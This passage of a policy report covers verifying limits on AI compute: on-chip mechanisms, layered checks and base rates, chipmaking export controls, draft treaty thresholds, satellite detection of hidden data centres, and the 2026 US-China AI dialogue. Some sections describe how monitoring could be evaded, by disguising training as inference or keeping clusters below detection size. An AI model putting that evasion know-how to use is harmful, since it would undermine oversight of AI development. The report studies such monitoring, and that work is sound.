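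Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work began in April 2026, they would be widespread enough between late 2031 and spring 2034. Chipmaking is concentrated enough for a few governments to impose such mechanisms, but Ansari thinks this concentration could fade by about 2032 or last until about 2036. Both forecasts are rough, and the grades are one author's reading of the literature, but they suggest that a delay could mean missing the period when governments can impose the mechanisms.

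Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, listed the unsolved technical problems two years earlier. Several of those about compute have moved since:

| Problem listed in 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Classifying workloads | Moved most: tests on real chips, including tests against disguised training |
| Verifying chip location | Close to use: Nvidia has announced checks for some cloud companies |
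| Verifying workloads in detail | Some progress: repeatable inference and a design for recording traffic, but no complete system |
| Making hardware resist tampering | Little visible progress: detailed designs, but no independent test of a finished device |
| Enforcing limits on how buyers use compute | Little visible progress: mostly proposals |

Progress has been mainly on problems that a few researchers could study with existing chips. The other problems require new hardware, which is slower and far more expensive to develop.

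### Why researchers combine several checks

In 2025, Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a scheme with six layers of verification. The layers include security features built into chips, network taps, sensors outside the chip, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. Someone who can falsify a chip's readings may still be unable to change the current in a cable or prevent an engineer from reporting the deception.

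Combining checks also helps with the base-rate problem, though it matters how inspectors combine them. Suppose three independent checks each catch 60% of forbidden jobs and wrongly flag 5% of permitted ones. Among the same 1,000 jobs as before:

- If one alarm is enough to start an investigation, inspectors catch 9.4 of the 10 forbidden jobs but also investigate 141 permitted ones.
- If at least two checks must agree, they catch 6.5 forbidden jobs and investigate only about 7 permitted ones.

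An inspector might start with inexpensive checks on everyone and reserve visits and re-runs for cases where several checks suggest a violation. The checks won't be fully independent, because a disguise that makes training look like inference to a probe measuring electric current may also work against a power meter. Checks on known data centres also won't find undeclared ones.

Adding checks also creates more ways for secrets to leak. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's design and even the text that users typed. A developer could reasonably suspect that a foreign inspector's probe was meant to steal its model. Measuring less often might reduce the risk. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe took 10 million readings a second, but accuracy barely fell when they kept only one in 256. The meter in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations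 needed only two readings a second, which would probably reveal much less about the model.

Hardware in the owner's hands also has to resist attack, though Ansari argues that it doesn't have to be unbreakable. For a company, breaking the protection should cost more than obeying the rules. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably break into a single chip, but breaking into thousands would be impractical, and inspectors could look for signs of damage. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a similar approach when it seals nuclear equipment. The approach works less well against a flaw secretly added at the factory, because one flaw could affect every chip produced there.

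### Who pays for the research

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funding body, commissioned the 2025 FlexHEG report. Much of the experimental work since then has come from small non-profit programmes. Pivotal Research supported Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson and Cankaya are affiliated with MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI development. Both studies of current in a chip's power cables used an H200 hosted by the company Amodo Design.

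That is enough for experiments on existing chips. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their traffic recorder to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The estimate of 18 months to 4 years for a secure AI chip assumes that leading chip companies do the work, but Nvidia has a commercial reason to avoid features that foreign customers might mistake for a backdoor. Ansari recommends that governments fund this development before passing laws that depend on it.

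## International coordination

No treaty limits the compute that a country or company may use for AI, and no international body counts chips or inspects data centres. By early December 2026, coordination consisted of restrictions by the United States, the Netherlands and Japan on sales of chipmaking machines, and talks that the American and Chinese governments had begun about the risks of AI. Those talks had produced no published commitment about chips or training. In April, Ansari described the proposals for international rules on compute as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation.

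### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines

The United States could not cut China off from chipmaking machines by itself, because ASML is Dutch and other important suppliers, such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon, are Japanese. The three governments reportedly reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands followed in September.

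The Dutch rule mattered most for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which print chip patterns with deep ultraviolet light. They print coarser patterns than the extreme ultraviolet machines, which the Dutch government had already kept out of China. But a factory can still make fairly advanced chips with immersion machines by exposing each wafer several times, as the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has done for Huawei.

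The Dutch and Japanese rules are narrower than the American ones. They list machines and do not name China, although China was plainly the main concern. Dutch and Japanese officials decide applications case by case, whereas BIS applies a presumption of denial to exports to advanced Chinese-owned chip factories. Neither country copied the American ban on citizens helping such factories.

Some of the differences between the American, Dutch and Japanese controls later disappeared. In October 2023, the US extended its controls to two older chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML when sold to advanced Chinese factories. ASML then needed an American licence for these sales, although the Dutch government allowed them. The Netherlands took over that licensing in September 2024 and added some measuring and inspection equipment to its controls in April 2025. Japan also expanded its control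 list in 2024. The gaps gave Chinese factories time to buy equipment. ASML reported that China accounted for 49% of its machine sales in each of the first two quarters of 2024, mostly older models that remained legal to sell there.

All of this depends on separate national laws, which each government can change on its own. The established forum for such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was little help because it works by consensus and Russia, as a member, can block decisions.

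### A draft treaty to halt large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, could cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop progress towards it, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the monitoring.

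The draft sets these limits on training:

- It bans any run above 10^24 FLOP.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can examine the code and data. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- A run below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission.
- Companies may keep running models that predate the treaty, but may not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

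The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would start at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, which only triggers extra duties. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the proposed limit, and training the largest Llama 3 model took 38 times the limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that were already above it in mid-2025. They chose a low figure because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models from the same amount of compute. The technical body could exempt some work, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

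Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster in its territory with more computing power than 16 H100s, bring the chips into declared facilities and register them. The register would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Owners would keep their property, and a large data centre could stay where it was, but a company with a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger building and use it remotely.

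Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster, computing with 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the slower speed assumed earlier, the same runs would take 18 days and five years. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore do small runs but would struggle to complete a banned one.

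Inspectors would have continuous access to the declared sites. They could use cameras and the methods described in the previous section, and could require slow connections between chips to prevent large training runs. If the technical body decided that these checks could not rule out forbidden work, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

Under the switch-off rule, the treaty could start before the methods in the previous section are ready, but chip owners would bear the burden until they are. The draft also has looser rules for sensitive sites such as military data centres, where foreign inspectors might get less physical access. That concession may be unavoidable, but these are the sites a rival would most want to inspect.

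The treaty would require new chips to be tracked from the factory to a declared site, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally be allowed to sell chips to one another but would refuse to sell to non-members in most cases. China would gain a lot because the treaty would replace the American restrictions with a presumption that sales could go ahead. The United States and China would both have to approve transfers of chipmaking machines, so the United States could still keep ASML's best machines out of Chinese factories.

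Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty, the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse the monitoring. They also say that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Restricting research as well as chips

A cap on training compute weakens as algorithms improve, so the draft treaty also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips, and ways to train across scattered sites and so escape monitoring. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could detect violations of such a ban.

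The paper lists 28 possible measures, five of which are not verification in the usual sense. Eight target secret projects. These include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, international search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to declared organisations such as today's AI companies, which might have to accept resident auditors, run software that scans their code for banned methods, and have several employees sign statements that no forbidden work is under way. The other eight check what declared chips are doing or keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

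Several of the proposed verification methods have precedents. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though no member has ever used that right. Scher includes lie detectors among the methods but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. Even if the tests were used only to prompt further investigation, they could put many innocent researchers under suspicion.

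The hardest problem for the treaty is that a good part of the research it bans could be done on clusters of up to 16 H100s, which it leaves unmonitored. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s can perform that many operations in less than four days at the useful speed assumed earlier.

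Two things make AI research easier to restrict. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. The number of people able to advance the field is also limited, plausibly to thousands or tens of thousands. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also depends on people still doing most of the work. AI systems that do research are easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers, though monitoring them closely would raise fewer objections about rights.

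### Proposals with higher limits

Other treaty proposals would allow far larger models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals and finds thresholds in four: the Scher draft, a "pause button" proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Banned above | Licensed or monitored above | Largest cluster allowed, in H100s at 16-bit speed |
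|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No fixed limit; monitored above 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 10,000; licensed above about 100 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 101,000; licensed above about 1,000 |

The threshold for Aguirre's proposed ban is a thousand times higher than the one in the Scher draft. Licensed developers could train models well above the American state thresholds, and a cluster of the largest permitted size could reach 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days at the useful speed assumed earlier. The proposal relies on developer licences, approval before training, a chip registry, limits on connections between chips, and off-switches. Koopmanschap and Barten found no measure for locating hidden chips in either Aguirre's proposal or the one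 by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

A high limit would disrupt the industry less and should be easier to negotiate, but it would be of little use to anyone who thinks a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could already be dangerous.

### Controlling declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, ask whether governments could enforce any such treaty as its threshold falls. They divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling the chips countries have declared, tracking new chips so that they all reach monitored sites, and finding existing chips that have been hidden.

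Some researchers expect inspectors to be able to control declared chips even if the threshold for forbidden training runs is low, because every declared chip would be monitored whatever the threshold. If monitoring left doubts, power to the whole building could be cut. Costs would still rise as the threshold fell, because more owners would have enough chips to break the rules.

New chips are also manageable because few companies can make them, and governments could halt production at a handful of factories if tracking failed. If thresholds were much lower, a country might be able to build a secret factory for simpler chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are not very worried about this, because such a factory would be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

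Inspectors who fail to find hidden chips have no fallback, such as cutting the power or halting production, because they cannot switch off a building they do not know about. If new chips were tracked perfectly, the search would only have to succeed once, when the treaty began. But the starting stock is large and the records are incomplete. Epoch AI's data cover 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million (78%) to the company that owned them, and attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

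Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal which data centres they are in. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15% of the chips, about 3 million, though it did not aim to list every site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many more through sales records, permits and informants. That would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, 1% of which would be enough for a 10,000-chip cluster.

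### How small a data centre a satellite can find

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. What gives a site away is mainly its cooling equipment:

- **10,000 H100s.** The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large chillers of a kind that few buildings of that size have.
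- **1,000 H100s.** The site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- **100 H100s.** Everything fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units.

The figure of 10 megawatts comes from one public experiment, in which a program was trained to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four of those. Intelligence agencies may do better.

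Electricity records also have limits as a way to find AI chips. Inspectors could plausibly visit the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw steady power around the clock, so high electricity use does not prove that a building contains AI chips.

A site of 10,000 H100s, at the edge of what satellites reliably find, could do a great deal of training. At the useful speed assumed earlier, it would perform in one year:

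10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

That is above the American state thresholds and about 126 times the limit in the Scher draft, which such a site would pass in three days. The same calculation gives the smallest site that could break each proposed ban within a year:

| Ban | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Approximate power | Could a satellite find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
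| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 0.08 megawatts | No |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 0.8 megawatts | Probably not |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 8 megawatts | Uncertain |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 79 megawatts | Yes, unless the owner hides it well |

The stricter the treaty, therefore, the harder it is to check for hidden sites. Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 10,000 chips findable, are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find, yet they set their own threshold at 16. To find the smaller clusters, they rely on sales records, police powers, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Those methods might work in a country whose government wants to find the chips, but they would work much less well if the government itself were hiding them.

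The easier treaty would become harder to verify as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^27 FLOP falls to 10^26 FLOP in about two years. A site too small for satellites to detect reliably could then train such a model within a year or so.

All these estimates assume that nobody has disguised the building. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that an owner who tried hard could hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

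### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments agreed to regular talks on AI when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. The White House said the new forum would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' announcements. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. They match closely, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

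Neither announcement mentions compute. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the planned channel had no starting date and that the governments had not said which incidents it would cover or what information they would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country.

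In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he still describes the channel as something the governments are establishing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The commitment would be significant if both militaries followed it, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. It also concerns military uses of AI, so it would not restrict anyone's chips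 or training runs.

The dispute over chips continued alongside the talks. BIS released its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said after the meeting that the US would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two presidents were expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

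### China's position and its own chips

China says it wants to cooperate on AI safety. In Shenzhen, Xi called on China and the United States to guard against AI's risks together and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Beijing had earlier called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, The Express Tribune reported (*China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). China objects to the American chip controls and has not publicly offered to limit its training runs or declare its chips.

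That position is understandable because China has fewer chips. A freeze at current levels could leave it permanently behind, and a register of its clusters would help Washington decide what to restrict next. The Scher draft addresses part of the problem by letting members buy chips from one another.

China's domestic industry makes a treaty harder to monitor. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. This is about 1% of Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million, but the chips come from factories that do not depend on TSMC. Inspectors would therefore need access to SMIC as well as to plants in Taiwan and South Korea. American and allied controls have kept Chinese output small, which makes it easier to count, but they also encourage China to expand a supply chain that foreign governments cannot observe.

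### Calls for a slowdown and the American refusal

The most prominent call to slow AI development in 2026 was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. It proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, since the other two depend on competitors and governments. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

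In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. She was responding to an essay in which Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of such systems.

In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI, though he added that the technology needed careful watching. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's appeal for joint work on safety. The leaders did differ, but the contrast is easy to exaggerate because neither proposed a slowdown.

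### Rivalry and verification as obstacles to a treaty

Chris McGuire, the former American official who criticised the H200 approvals, argued that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations could support. The United States is ahead in AI, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to stop. Scher and colleagues support his argument with their estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

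The same estimate also supports a treaty, because it shows how little either country could achieve by stopping alone. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while they were bitter rivals. But those governments already feared the weapons, whereas Trump has called AI "almost completely good". McGuire's judgement fits the events of 2026 well but is weaker as a forecast, since a serious accident could change what both governments want.

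Ansari places more emphasis on how immature the verification methods are, and argues that governments should fund verification research now because a country will not give up a strategic advantage in return for a promise it cannot check. Koopmanschap and Barten add that better monitoring would let permitted work continue without shutdowns, so countries would give up less by joining a treaty and it would be easier to support.

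Governments could reach a first agreement on compute before all the research is finished. Inspectors can already count chips at a declared site and confirm that a building has no power. Scher and colleagues mention the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. A first compute agreement could likewise cover only sites above 10 megawatts and require governments to declare them. Limits on smaller clusters could be added once there is a way to find those clusters.

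Even that would require each government to believe the other's declarations about its own territory. Koopmanschap and Barten do not explain how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen after an inspector finds a violation. Under the Scher draft, the response to a violation would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to action that disrupts the offending project. A government considering the treaty would have to decide whether it was prepared to disrupt a nuclear-armed rival's project or have its own disrupted.
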